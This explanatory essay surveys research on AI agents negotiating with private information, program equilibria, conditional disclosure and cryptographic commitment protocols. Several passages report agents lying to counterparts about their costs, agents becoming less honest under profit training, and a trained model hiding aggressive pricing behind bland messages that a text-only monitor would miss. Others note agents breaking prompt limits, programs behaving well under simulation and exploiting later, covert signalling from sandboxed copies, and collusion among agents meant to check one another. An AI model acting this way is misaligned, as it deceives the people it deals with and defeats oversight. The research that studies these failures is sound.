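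Miceli-Barone and colleagues think that informed agents concede towards the extreme opening offers of uninformed ones. A seller that knows the buyer's limit is 100 has no reason to ask for more, but a buyer that doesn't know the seller's cost might open at 20. If they then concede at the same pace, they will meet at 60. If the seller hadn't known the limit and had opened at 120, they would have met at 70, so the seller's knowledge saves the buyer 10.

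The agents' instructions may also matter. An example prompt from this experiment described a market vendor hoping for a "modest profit" and a shopper willing to pay a little for convenience. Erdogan and colleagues instead told their agents that only their own payoff counted and that fairness earned nothing. An agent told this has more reason to use what it knows, and when it also makes the only offer, it only needs to name a price slightly below the buyer's limit.

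### Would a better counterpart make exposure expensive?

An AI agent that knows what the other side wants does not necessarily get a better deal. Cosentino and colleagues had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, warranty and interior, and gave some of them a ranked list of the other side's priorities. When only the seller had the list, the seller's average result fell from 0.45 to 0.40 and the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale from 0 for walking away to 1 for an agent's ideal deal.

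The share of talks that failed also rose, from 13 to 22 per cent. If the averages cover only completed deals, as they do in the paper's second experiment, the exposed buyer did about as well overall (0.56, compared with 0.57 before) and the informed seller did clearly worse (0.31, compared with 0.39). When only the buyer had the list, neither side's result changed by more than the margin of error.

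The agents' reasoning showed that they understood the lists. But when they moved an offer towards what the other side wanted, they seldom asked for anything in return. Sellers that gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as sellers that kept it. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

The problem persisted when Cosentino and colleagues instructed agents to name a concession and a matching demand before each offer. Among informed agents, failed talks rose from 13 to 20 per cent, and the deals they reached were no more efficient. The main experiment used only one model, Qwen3-235B, from 2025. The lists revealed priorities rather than limits, so the results apply more to contracts with many terms than to haggling over price.

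Agents also exploit a known weakness less than theory predicts. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller negotiated an order quantity and a payment, and their prompts stated how much each side lost by every round of delay. When each round cut a deal's value by 60 per cent for the buyer but only 10 per cent for the seller, buyers got 40 per cent of the gain, compared with a predicted share of about 13 per cent. With these losses reversed, buyers got 71 per cent, compared with a predicted share of about 91 per cent. Both sides always knew these figures, so the experiment cannot show how much buyers would have gained by hiding their impatience.

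More reasoning effort might not close the gap. Erdogan and colleagues ran their models at low reasoning effort, which could have limited how the models used exact values. But when Liang and Xu varied GPT-5.2's reasoning effort, higher effort made the agents settle sooner and did not detectably change how they divided the gain.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, as a buyer that knew the seller's limit, rewarding it with its share of the gain. The seller was untrained. Training lowered the average price by 45 per cent of the available gain, which would be 27 in the running case. The trained buyer also got lower prices when neither side knew the other's limit, but the fall was only 12 to 21 per cent. Some of the difference may reflect practice, because the buyer had trained only when it knew the seller's limit.

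Training doesn't always produce a better negotiator. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first trained two small models to imitate a stronger model's recorded negotiations. This roughly doubled the small models' share of the gain but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then restored the number of deals, but the models lost some of the extra share. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model to play both roles against itself, the outcome favoured the seller, and total gains fell by up to 14 per cent of what was available.

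Agents lose little by revealing their limits in long negotiations, and this therefore seems to be largely because untrained counterparts bargain poorly. An owner who reveals a limit for this reason is relying on a weakness that a rival may be able to remove with a training run, and the owner will rarely know if that has happened. If the counterpart can make a single final offer, an owner who reveals a limit already loses a lot.

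### How agents handle their own secrets

An agent can protect its limit by lying about it, and the agents of Miceli-Barone and colleagues often misled their counterparts. Uninformed agents facing an informed one were fairly trusting, averaging between 2.25 and 2.7 on a scale from 0 (complete distrust) to 4 (complete trust), where 2 meant weighing claims critically. Misleading them did not help the informed agents, who still ended up with the smaller share. GPT-5.2 gave the trust ratings and was also one of the five models tested, so small differences between models may not mean much.

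A lie can also prevent a deal. In one conversation that Erdogan and colleagues published, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4 and a GPT-5.1 buyer had a limit of 26.6. The buyer offered 25. The seller noted in its private reasoning that this would be profitable, but told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. The buyer believed this and raised its offer only to 26. The seller refused, and both got nothing.

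Training for profit made agents less honest, though nobody rewarded them for lying. Trained buyers' honesty ratings fell by 0.35 and trained sellers' by as much as 0.72, on a scale from 0 to 4. After one form of seller training, the average price exceeded the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer usually bought at a loss. In the example that Miceli-Barone and colleagues reproduce from a model trained against itself, the messages stayed bland while the prices became much more aggressive, so a monitor that read only the text would have missed the change.

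An AI agent's offers can reveal private information even if its messages don't. In Liang and Xu's experiment, only the buyer knew whether demand for the product would be high or low. Buyers that made the first offer asked for 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, so a seller could often infer the demand from the opening offer. Revealing demand this way isn't necessarily a mistake, because buyers that open also reveal it in the equilibrium Liang and Xu used as a benchmark. High-demand buyers tried to pass for low-demand ones about 14 per cent of the time. They did so least when they were impatient, although in theory that is when they have the strongest reason to try.

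When Liang and Xu's agents could exchange only numbers and no words, agreement fell only from 98.9 to 96.4 per cent. The average split between buyers and sellers hardly changed, although it shifted for some models. Language may matter more in open-ended talks. According to Liang and Xu, Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which 286 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, and found across 182,812 negotiations that warm language influenced the results.

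The speed of an agent's concessions can be just as revealing. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five models, all older than most of those that Erdogan and colleagues tested. In each round, buyers using Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up an average of 67 per cent of the remaining distance to their limit, while buyers using o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, gave up 47 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash captured 24 per cent of the gain as a buyer, compared with 47 per cent for o3, and closed 86 per cent of the possible deals, compared with 98 per cent for o3. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that a buyer that concedes quickly shows the seller what it is willing to pay, but the five models differ in many other ways, so the tournament cannot prove that this caused the difference in results.

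In the running case, a buyer that opens at 50 and concedes at the faster rate would offer 83.5 and then 94.6. At the slower rate, it would offer 73.5 and then 86. If a seller knew that the buyer always conceded 47 per cent of the remaining distance to its limit, it could calculate that limit from the first two offers, because 50 + 23.5/0.47 = 100. Real agents are less regular, but a seller that has dealt with many copies of the same model could estimate its usual rate.

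The most successful sellers in the tournament drew out this information without asking for it. Sellers using o3 opened at about three times their cost, compared with about twice for the other models, and then lowered their prices quickly. They got 88 per cent of the gain when selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash buyers but 68 per cent when the buyers also used o3, because the price each buyer paid depended on how firmly it resisted.

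Agents sometimes break the limits in their prompts under such pressure. When no price could benefit both sides in the tournament, GPT-4.1 sellers facing an o3 buyer accepted a price below their own cost 11.5 per cent of the time. In Liang and Xu's experiment, one side accepted a loss in 19.2 per cent of negotiations between the weakest models, but in 0.6 per cent or fewer between stronger ones. Claude Sonnet 5 made a different kind of error in the price negotiations of Erdogan and colleagues. It tried to accept a loss-making offer 13 times in 270 negotiations, and in 11 of those cases it had written in its reasoning that it should refuse.

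An owner who wants a price cap to hold should therefore add ordinary software that blocks any deal above it. Liang and Xu recommend such a check on both sides for weaker models. The check would also be much simpler for the counterpart to inspect than the model.

### Inspecting programs and weights

In all of these experiments, agents learned about each other from facts in their prompts or from the negotiation itself. None of them could examine another agent's weights or activations, or read its private reasoning. A seller that could rehearse on its own copy of the buyer's model might do much better than these agents did. The agents that Cosentino and colleagues studied were bad at planning several moves ahead, but this seller wouldn't need to plan, because it could try many approaches on the copy and keep what works.

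The closest evidence comes from program games, where the best model Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested could usually predict whether a short program would cooperate. This suggests that agents could understand a simple bargaining rule. But using such a prediction to get a better price is harder, and the car buyers and sellers failed to do it.

These studies also leave out joint disclosure. Researchers could test it with open-weight models, using a buyer that values the item at 100 but has a software-enforced spending cap of 60. One group of sellers would see nothing, a second would see proof of the cap, a third would see the cap and the value, and a fourth would also get a copy of the buyer's model to practise on. Comparing the buyer's results against the second and third groups would measure how much it loses by revealing its value. Any further loss against the fourth group would measure how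 much it loses by exposing its habits and flaws.

A firm price cap already protects the buyer when price is the only issue, so the experiment should include caps that can fail and deals with other terms. The sellers should also have been trained for profit under the same conditions, because tests with untrained sellers would probably understate how much exposure hurts the buyer.

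## Revealing information only to a counterpart that is bound in return

In the war example, the strong country keeps inspectors out because they would find its weak point as well as its army. It could safely let them in if its opponent had already bound itself to leave the weak point alone and offer an acceptable share of the territory. DiGiovanni and Clifton generalize this idea to a design in which each agent's program reveals private information only if the other's is committed to using it in an agreed way.

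### Program games

The design builds on program games, in which each program can read the other before acting. In *Program Equilibrium*, Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) gives the example of two programmers who must each decide whether to open their disk space to public use. Suppose each gets 3 if both share and 1 if neither does. If only one shares, that programmer gets 0 and the other gets 4. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, since each does better by refusing whatever the other does, and so both end up with 1.

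Now suppose both programmers submit a program that shares if the other program's text is identical to its own and refuses otherwise. The texts match, so both programs share and each programmer gets 3. If one programmer submits a different program, the other's program refuses, which leaves the first programmer with at most 1. Neither can gain by changing programs, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

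Tennenholtz extended this to any game with finitely many players and strategies. Each program contains a plan and a set of punishments. If all the programs are identical, they carry out the plan. If one player submits a different program, the others choose the actions that make that player's best possible payoff as low as they can. These programs can support any outcome that gives every player at least its payoff under punishment. Game theorists call such a result a folk theorem. Folk theorems usually concern repeated games, where players can punish each other in later rounds, but programs that read each other can make the threat work in a single round.

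*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proved a similar result for commitment devices, a broader category covering anything that fixes a player's action in response to the other players' devices. Neither result deals with private information.

### A device that also decides what to reveal

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's device, a response function determines the agent's action and a disclosure function determines whether the agent reveals its type. Both depend on which device the counterpart has submitted. Disclosure is verifiable, so an agent can withhold its type but cannot misrepresent it.

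| Counterpart's device | Disclosure function | Response function |
|---|---|---|
| The expected one | Reveals the agent's type | Carries out the plan for the types revealed |
| Any other | Reveals nothing | Carries out the punishment |

In symbols, let *t* be the types of both agents, μ the plan and τ the punishment. Agent *i* expects its counterpart *j* to submit the device *d*ⱼ. The disclosure function *y*ᵢ and the response function *r*ᵢ are then:

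- *y*ᵢ = 1 (reveal) if *j* submits *d*ⱼ, and 0 (stay silent) otherwise
- *r*ᵢ = μᵢ(*t*) if *j* submits *d*ⱼ, and τᵢ otherwise

An agent submits the same device whatever its type, so the counterpart learns nothing about that type by recognising the device. Checking the device's identity also avoids a deadlock in which each agent waits to find out whether the other will reveal its type before deciding whether to reveal its own.

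### The theorem and its proof

The theorem uses two conditions. A set of payoffs is feasible if some plan produces it. It is interim individually rational if every type of every player expects at least as much as it could secure under punishment. "Interim" means that each player knows its own type but not the other's. For a player *j* of type *t*ⱼ with payoff *x*ⱼ(*t*ⱼ), the second condition is:

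*x*ⱼ(*t*ⱼ) ≥ max E[*u*ⱼ(*t*, *a*ⱼ, τ)]

Here *u*ⱼ is player *j*'s payoff when it takes action *a*ⱼ against the punishment τ. The maximum is over all of *j*'s actions, and E is the average over the other player's possible types. The same punishment must work against every type of *j*.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that meet both conditions. In the running case, where either side can hold the other to zero by refusing to trade, the agents could agree to reveal their limits to each other and split every gain evenly. The buyer with a limit of 70 and the seller with a cost of 40, who failed to trade with sealed prices, would then reach a deal.

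The proof first shows that the devices can carry out the plan. If both agents submit the expected devices, both reveal their types, which gives them the information the plan requires.

Suppose instead that the seller submits a different device. The buyer's device then reveals nothing and punishes the seller. It doesn't need information about the seller's type, because the same punishment works against every type. By the second condition, even the seller's best response to the punishment earns it no more than the plan would have. So no type of seller gains by switching devices, and the same argument applies to the buyer.

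The converse also holds. If the devices gave some type less than it could secure under any punishment, that type could do better by switching to a device that simply takes its best action, so the original devices would not have been in equilibrium.

The plan does not have to be incentive compatible, because a weak country that wants a strong country's share cannot prove that it is strong.

### Peace in the war example

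If the second country is strong, war would leave it with 60 and the first country with 20, and if it is weak, the amounts would be reversed.

The strong country's device admits inspectors only if the first country's device commits to giving the strong country a share of 70 and not attacking its weak point. Each country keeps what it would have lost by fighting, so the strong country gets 70 instead of 60 and the first country gets 30 instead of 20.

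In DiGiovanni and Clifton's plan, the second country's share equals its chance of winning a war, so a weak country gets 30 and the first country keeps 70. Without the devices, the first country would have offered a weak country 20 and kept 80. If the second country is equally likely to be weak or strong, the first country averages 50 with or without the plan. It still has a reason to accept the plan, because the second country's device would fight if the first country used any other device, leaving the first country with an average of only 40.

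A plan that gave the first country 20 if it was weak and 70 if it was strong would also keep the peace, and that country would average 55. The theorem allows both plans.

The threat of punishment works only if the punisher hides its private information from the player it would punish. Suppose the first country would gain 15 by attacking the weak point. If the second country admitted inspectors before it knew whether the first country was committed, the first country could refuse to commit, fight and attack the weak point. Fighting would then give it an average of 55 instead of 40. The plan would fail because DiGiovanni and Clifton's plan gives it only 50. With three or more players, the punishers reveal their types to one another so that they can coordinate, but not to the deviator.

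### What happens with weaker tools

In *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, Forges (2013) studies players who can make conditional commitments but cannot prove their types. Equilibrium payoffs must then be incentive compatible as well as feasible and interim individually rational. In the war example, a settlement that always avoids war must give both types of the second country the same share, because otherwise the type with the smaller share would claim to be the other.

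Suppose that share is 60. The first country keeps 40, which is just enough if the second country has a 50 per cent chance of being strong, because always fighting would also give the first country 40 on average. If that chance is only 20 per cent, fighting would give it 52 on average, so it would refuse. With proof of strength, DiGiovanni and Clifton's plan would give it 62. Whether peace requires proof therefore depends on how likely the second country is to be strong.

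In *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012), each contract can depend on the others' Gödel codes, numbers that encode their full text. When players have private information, these contracts support fewer outcomes than a central designer could. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that a device in this framework can reveal its owner's type, meaning the owner's private information, and punish others that don't reveal theirs, but it reveals the type unconditionally. It therefore gives away that information even to a counterpart that reveals nothing.

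The table, adapted from DiGiovanni and Clifton, shows what is sufficient for an equilibrium payoff in addition to the theorem's two conditions.

| | Agents can reveal only their whole type | Agents can also reveal part of their type |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional disclosure | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| Unconditional disclosure | Full unravelling or incentive compatibility | Full unravelling, or incentive compatibility after unravelling |

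If the second country could show its army without showing its weak point, it would not need conditional disclosure to avoid war. But the first country would offer a strong opponent only 60, so a device that makes disclosure conditional on a share of 70 would still have some value.

Partial disclosure does not always prevent conflict. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of a village at the foot of a mountain, with its warriors camped somewhere above it. Warriors who camp higher up are stronger. The village can reveal as much about the camp's location as it likes. If they fight, an invader wants to land paratroopers close to the camp, while the village wants them to land high up and far away.

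On a strength scale from 0 to 1, villages with strength up to about 0.38 stay silent, because an uninformed invader will land at 0.38, above their own camps. The invader offers them nothing, and they fight. When the village's strength is between about 0.18 and 0.38, conditional disclosure allows a settlement that would leave the invader better off and the village no worse off.

Conditional disclosure sometimes benefits the agents at someone else's expense. In the contest that Kovenock and colleagues studied, two firms that both pay their bids do best by hiding how much they value the prize. Both could instead reveal their values on condition that the firm with the higher value bids a token amount and the other bids nothing. A firm with a value of 0.8 would still win 80 per cent of the time but pay almost nothing, so its expected profit would rise from 0.32 to almost 0.64. Whoever normally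 benefits from the bids would lose nearly all of them.

### Programs that simulate each other

Matching texts exactly is fragile, because two programs that behave identically but differ by one space will punish each other. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that responds to behaviour instead. With a small probability ε, it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action.

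Two such programs simulate each other until one cooperates unconditionally, and every program further up the chain then copies that cooperation. If ε is 1 per cent, this takes about 100 levels of simulation on average. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates only 1 per cent of the time.

DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this to private information. With two agents, the program works roughly as follows:

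1. To choose an action, it simulates whether the counterpart would reveal its type. If not, it punishes.
2. If the counterpart would reveal its type, the program carries out its part of the plan unconditionally with probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the counterpart's action and carries out its own part only if the counterpart would do the same.
3. To decide on disclosure, the program reveals its owner's type unconditionally with probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the counterpart's disclosure and action. It reveals the type if the counterpart would also reveal its own type and follow the plan.

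A program may run two simulations at each level, and each of these may run two more. If every program stopped independently, more and more of them would have to stop at once for the process to end. All programs at the same level therefore use the same random number between 0 and 1, and they act unconditionally if it is below ε. The process ends when two consecutive levels have numbers below ε, which is certain to happen eventually. Another rule cuts short some simulations of the counterpart's disclosure function so that a hostile program cannot keep the process running for ever.

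The programs cannot detect which level they are on. A program that could detect that it was inside a simulation might cooperate there and then exploit its counterpart in the real negotiation.

A small risk of exploitation remains, because the program sometimes cooperates without checking the counterpart's behaviour. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that a deviator can gain at most *ū*((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where *ū* is the highest payoff any player can get (60 in the running case). A smaller ε reduces the risk but lengthens the simulation, because it takes an average of (1 + ε)/ε² levels to get two consecutive numbers below ε.

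| ε | Most a deviator can gain in the running case | Average number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.1 | 110 |
| 1% | 1.22 | 10,100 |
| 0.1% | 0.12 | 1,001,000 |

If the number of simulations doubled at every level, even 110 levels would be impossible to compute. A practical program would have to store and reuse results, which should work because simulations of the same function at the same level use the same random numbers and give the same answer. But thousands of levels would still take a lot of computation if each simulation meant running a large language model.

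The bound on the deviator's gain also covers only one negotiation. The program can reveal its owner's type by chance even when it goes on to punish the counterpart. With ε at 1 per cent, a counterpart that tried 100 times with fresh random numbers would have about a 63 per cent chance of learning the type.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) shows that simulation-based programs cannot achieve all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's folk theorem without shared randomness. To achieve all of them, agents that use these programs need a shared source of random numbers that neither can manipulate.

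Programs can also avoid endless simulation by searching for a proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to a set length, that its counterpart will cooperate with it. Two copies cooperate if the permitted length is large enough, and no counterpart can exploit the program because the proof system proves only true statements. The proof search removes the remaining risk in the simulation approach, but the results concern the Prisoner's Dilemma, not the disclosure of private types.

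### Testing the assumptions

DiGiovanni and Clifton present their design as an ideal standard and say that current AI systems lack the transparency and the ability to make commitments that it requires.

Duclaux and colleagues show how this approach can fail when agents see only part of each other's programs. A player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its counterpart but takes any action the player wants. If both players can do this, the only pure equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, as if neither program could read the other. Black-box testing has this weakness because a program can behave well on every test and then act differently in the real negotiation.

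Partial transparency can still help agents cooperate. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency increased how much cooperation equilibria could sustain. It also increased cooperation in a model where more successful programs become more common. Duclaux and colleagues see this as a danger when agents are meant to check one another, because it could help them collude.

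A buyer can estimate how reliable its reading of the seller's program needs to be. In the running case, suppose that without disclosure the buyer completes 70 per cent of its deals at a price of 70, for an expected gain of 21. If it reveals its limit, it gains 30 from a seller that is bound to a price of 70, and 5 from one that only looks bound and charges 95. Disclosure is then worthwhile only if the seller is more than 64 per cent likely to be bound.

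Such confidence is hard to justify with neural networks. DiGiovanni and Clifton think that learned strategies could replace the hard-coded parts of their program, but doubt that independently trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated. In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) study players that choose numerical parameters, such as those of a neural network, and whose behaviour depends on both players' parameters. They find that players learning to maximise their own payoffs can end up cooperating when their behaviour responds strongly enough to the other player's parameters. This suggests that networks might learn to cooperate conditionally, but a counterpart would still need a way to verify that they had.

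Inspectors can count an army, but reading an agent's prompt shows them only what its owner wrote. If the owner of the buyer's agent has a limit of 100 but writes 80, the agent will truthfully reveal 80. With a seller whose cost is 40, an even split then gives a price of 60 instead of 70. The owner risks losing sales when the seller's cost is between 80 and 100, but may find this worthwhile. The incentive to lie has moved from the agent to its owner. Unless the owner can prove the real limit, Forges's setting applies again, and agreements must be incentive compatible.

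The theorem assumes a common prior, meaning that the players start with the same beliefs about how likely each type is. In the war example, if the second country is equally likely to be strong or weak, the first country does better with a flat settlement that leaves it with 45 than by always fighting. If the first country thinks the chance of a strong opponent is only 20 per cent, it expects 52 from fighting and will refuse the settlement. DiGiovanni and Clifton's plan is less sensitive to such disagreements because it gives each country 10 more than war would, whichever type the second country is.

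**The agents need to agree on a plan.** In the running case, any price from 40 to 100 can be an equilibrium outcome. If the buyer's program expects a plan that sets the price at 60 and the seller's program expects one that sets it at 80, each will treat the other as a deviator, so they will reveal nothing and lose the sale. Safe Pareto improvements could limit the damage where failure is worse than giving in, but the agents would still need compatible ways of choosing a plan.

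**Commitments that cover all later uses of the information.** A seller that promises a price of 70 today could still use the buyer's limit next month. The first country's promise not to attack must likewise last as long as the weak point exists. The counterpart must also be bound before it learns anything. Forges (2016), in *Cheap talk and commitment in Bayesian games*, considers players who exchange unverified information first and can still reject a contract afterwards. In such bargaining, an agent cannot rely on the contract to protect what it has already said.

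An agent must read its counterpart's program before deciding whether to reveal private information, but the counterpart may find that information by reading the agent's own program. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting the code for an agent's strategy and its private information in separate modules. The agent could then show the rule "reveal the limit only to a program that will split the gain evenly" without showing the limit.

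If the two cannot be separated, both agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other's full code and report only what the commitment devices decided. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything that the other agent's device had refused to reveal. But such a message could be hard to recognise, because a copy that can choose between two harmless-looking reports can use that choice to tell its owner whether the other side's limit is above 80.

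## Proving a commitment while hiding the reasons for it

With conditional disclosure, the seller still learns the buyer's limit. A buyer that only wants the seller to believe it has a price cap of 60 would rather prove the cap and keep its limit secret. A mediator that both sides trusted could read the buyer's instructions and confirm the cap to the seller.

*Goethe's Second-Price Auction* (Moldovanu and Tietzel, 1998) describes what can go wrong. In January 1797, Goethe offered his epic poem *Hermann and Dorothea* to the publisher Vieweg. He gave a Counsel Böttiger a sealed note containing his demand and asked Vieweg to name a price. If Vieweg offered less than the demand, Goethe would take back the note unopened and there would be no deal. If Vieweg offered more, he would pay only the sum in the note.

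Vieweg's offer therefore decided whether he got the poem, but not what he paid. Suppose it was worth 1,500 talers to him and he offered 1,200. He would save nothing if the figure in the note was 1,000, and he would lose a profitable deal if it was 1,300. His best offer was exactly what the poem was worth to him. Goethe probably wanted to learn that amount, since publishers hid their sales from authors. The mediator also held Goethe to his demand. Without a mediator, Goethe could have heard the offer and then claimed that the figure in the note was higher.

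But Böttiger, whom Canetti and colleagues describe as Goethe's lawyer, wrote to Vieweg that he could not bid less than 200 Friedrichs d'or. That equalled the 1,000 talers in the note, and Vieweg offered exactly that. Goethe got the price he had asked for but never learned what Vieweg would have paid. Tietzel estimates that Vieweg made 2,600 talers on the first edition. A mediator for AI agents could also leak secrets, and one that handled thousands of negotiations would be a tempting target for bribery or hacking.

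### Committing to a hidden rule

Canetti and colleagues replace the mediator with cryptography. Their designer is the party that sets the terms, and its mechanism is a rule that turns the other party's report into an outcome, such as "sell at 5 to any buyer whose value is at least 5". The protocol has three steps:

1. The designer sends a cryptographic commitment, a string of numbers that fixes the rule without showing it, much like a sealed envelope. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the rule has certain properties. Such a proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.
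2. The other party reports its private information, such as its value for the item.
3. The designer announces the outcome and proves, again in zero knowledge, that the hidden rule produces this outcome from that report.

The designer might prove, for example, that the rule is incentive compatible and that nobody who reports honestly will lose by taking part. The protocol has to meet four requirements, where ε is a small probability that the parties choose in advance:

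- **Implementing.** If the designer follows the protocol, the hidden rule determines the outcome and every check succeeds.
- **Committing.** If the designer's messages pass the checks, the outcome comes from a rule with the stated properties that the designer fixed before it heard the report. Cheating goes unnoticed with probability at most ε.
- **Hiding.** Suppose two rules have the stated properties and give the same outcome. If the other party tries to guess from the messages which rule the designer used, its probability of answering "the first" differs by at most ε between the two cases.
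- **Computationally unobtrusive.** Honest parties do little more computing than they would with a published rule. Their work grows more slowly than any power of 1/ε or of the computing time available to an attacker.

Canetti and colleagues prove that a protocol can meet all four requirements for any rule if certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The guarantees, like those of web browser encryption, hold only against attackers with limited computing power.

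### A hidden price, step by step

In the simplest example from Canetti and colleagues, a seller commits to a secret price. Suppose the price is a whole number from 0 to 7 and the seller chooses 5, which is 101 in binary. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23. A public random draw picks two base numbers, here 2 and 3.

For each binary digit, the seller chooses a secret exponent. It raises 3 to that exponent if the digit is 1, and 2 if the digit is 0.

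| Digit | Secret exponent | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3⁴ = 81 | 12 |
| 0 | 6 | 2⁶ = 64 | 18 |
| 1 | 2 | 3² = 9 | 9 |

The buyer receives 12, 18 and 9 but can learn nothing about the digits from them, because each number is the remainder of both a power of 2 and a power of 3. For example, 2¹⁰ also leaves a remainder of 12.

A seller that knew this could cheat by claiming later that the first digit was 0 and the price was 1. With a number as small as 23, finding the second exponent takes seconds. With a large enough prime, no known method can find it in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, so the seller cannot change its price. A powerful quantum computer might be able to find the exponent.

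The buyer now reports its value. If the value is 6, the seller reveals the price of 5 and the three exponents. The buyer repeats the calculations, sees that they match and pays 5.

If the value is 2, there is no sale, and the seller has to prove that its price is at least 3 without revealing the price. A three-digit binary number is at least 3 if its first digit is 1 or its other two digits are both 1. So the seller proves that the first or second digit is 1, and that the first or third digit is 1.

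To prove that a digit is 1, the seller shows that it knows which power of 3 gives the number it sent. For the first digit, it can use a method known as the Schnorr protocol:

1. The seller picks a random number, say 5, and sends the remainder of 3⁵, which is 13.
2. The buyer replies with a random challenge, say 3.
3. The seller multiplies the challenge by its secret exponent, 4, and adds 5 to get 17. It sends 6, because powers of 3 repeat after every 11 steps.
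4. The buyer checks that 3⁶ and 13 × 12³ leave the same remainder, which is 16.

The random 5 disguises the secret exponent. A seller that did not know the exponent could prepare a correct answer to only one challenge, so it would succeed one time in 11. With a large prime, it would almost never succeed.

This would reveal that the first digit is 1, and therefore that the price is at least 4. To prove only that the first *or* second digit is 1, the seller runs the method for both digits at once. It may choose one of the two challenges itself, as long as the two add up to the buyer's number, so it can fake the answer for one digit but must know the exponent for the other. The buyer cannot tell which answer is fake, so it learns only that the price is between 3 and 7.

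Canetti and colleagues say that a smartwatch could do the calculations. Each party has to trust only its own software.

### What the outcome still reveals

A completed sale reveals the price, and the buyer may be able to work out the seller's cost from it, as it could from a posted price. A failed sale reveals that the price is higher than the buyer's report. A buyer that could keep testing the same hidden price might therefore report 0, then 1, then 2, until the seller accepted, so the seller should allow only one report for each commitment.

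Canetti and colleagues show how to reduce what a sale reveals. Suppose the seller offers two items at hidden prices of 5 and 6, and the buyer wants only one and values each at 7. The buyer gets the first item for 5 and learns only that the other costs at least 5. The seller can also hide the price of the item it sells by charging 8 with probability 5/8 and nothing otherwise. The average payment is still 5 and the buyer sees only an 8 or a 0, but the buyer has to accept the gamble.

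The protocol does not hide the other party's report. A buyer that honestly reports a value of 2 does not get the item, but the seller learns what it would have paid. Moldovanu and Tietzel note that the prospect of future deals would have given Vieweg a reason to bid less than the poem was worth to him. An earlier version of the paper by Canetti and colleagues described an extension that also hides the reports, but the extension gives the parties more possible moves, including threats.

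### Proving the cap of 60

In the running example, the buyer is the designer. Its rule takes the seller's asking price and returns yes or no. Suppose the hidden rule is "accept any price up to 60 per cent of the item's value, which is 100". The buyer commits to this rule and proves that the rule returns no for every price above 60. After the seller names a price, the buyer answers and proves that the answer follows from the rule.

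The seller should also ask for proof that the rule accepts every price up to 60, because a rule that refused everything would pass the first test. The seller can then safely ask for 60, and the buyer gains 40. The seller hasn't learned the buyer's value of 100 or the formula, although it may still guess the value if it knows how buyers usually choose their caps.

Unlike Goethe, the buyer has to reveal its cap, because the seller has no reason to lower its price for a cap it can't see.

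Hiding the value also makes an imperfect cap more convincing, because a seller that doesn't know the value expects to gain less by refusing 60.

The buyer doesn't have to prove anything about its model's weights if the short rule determines whether a payment goes through, like the software check recommended for weaker models. But a proof about the rule can't show that the owner will route every payment through it.

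### Binding the agent from outside

In the protocol of Canetti and colleagues, a designer that breaks its commitment fails a check, and others can then punish it. The cryptography does not impose the punishment, and it does not prevent the buyer's owner from abandoning the negotiation and sending a new agent with a higher cap.

The owner can arrange to lose money if it breaks the commitment. In escrow, a third party holds money and releases it under agreed conditions. A smart contract does the same with a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The owner could deposit a sum that goes to charity if the owner pays more than 60 for the item. The money shouldn't go to the seller, because the seller could agree to give it back.

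When the buyer's value is secret, the deposit must be large enough for the highest value the seller thinks possible. A forfeit of 40 is enough to hold a buyer with a value of 100 to a cap of 60. But if the seller thinks the value could be as high as 140, only a forfeit of 80 will convince it that the buyer will keep to the cap. A deposit of exactly 40 might also suggest that the value is about 100. The buyer should therefore deposit 80, which costs it little if it keeps to the cap and gets the money back.

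Neither device needs access to the agent's prompt or weights, but each can act only on what it can observe. So the seller could charge 60 for the item and 20 for a worthless accessory, or the owner could buy through another company. A blockchain also has no record of what two firms agreed elsewhere unless someone reports it.

Anyone can usually read a smart contract's rules, so the owner should include the cap and the forfeit but not the reasons for them. Canetti and colleagues note that smart contracts could also run their protocol's hidden rules, although the protocol doesn't need a blockchain.

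Agents can also exchange commitments to particular actions. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) object in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* that earlier designs for conditional commitment, including DiGiovanni and Clifton's, require agents to reveal their strategies or source code. In their alternative, each agent proposes its own next action, sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit to the combined plan. If all agents commit, the environment enforces the plan. Otherwise, each acts as it likes.

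If Tennenholtz's two programmers both propose to share their disk space and both commit, each gets 3. If either declines, both are free to refuse, and each gets 1. Zhu and colleagues prove that cooperation is an equilibrium of this game. Their agents learned what to propose and when to commit through reinforcement learning, and in experiments earned more than agents trained with several earlier methods.

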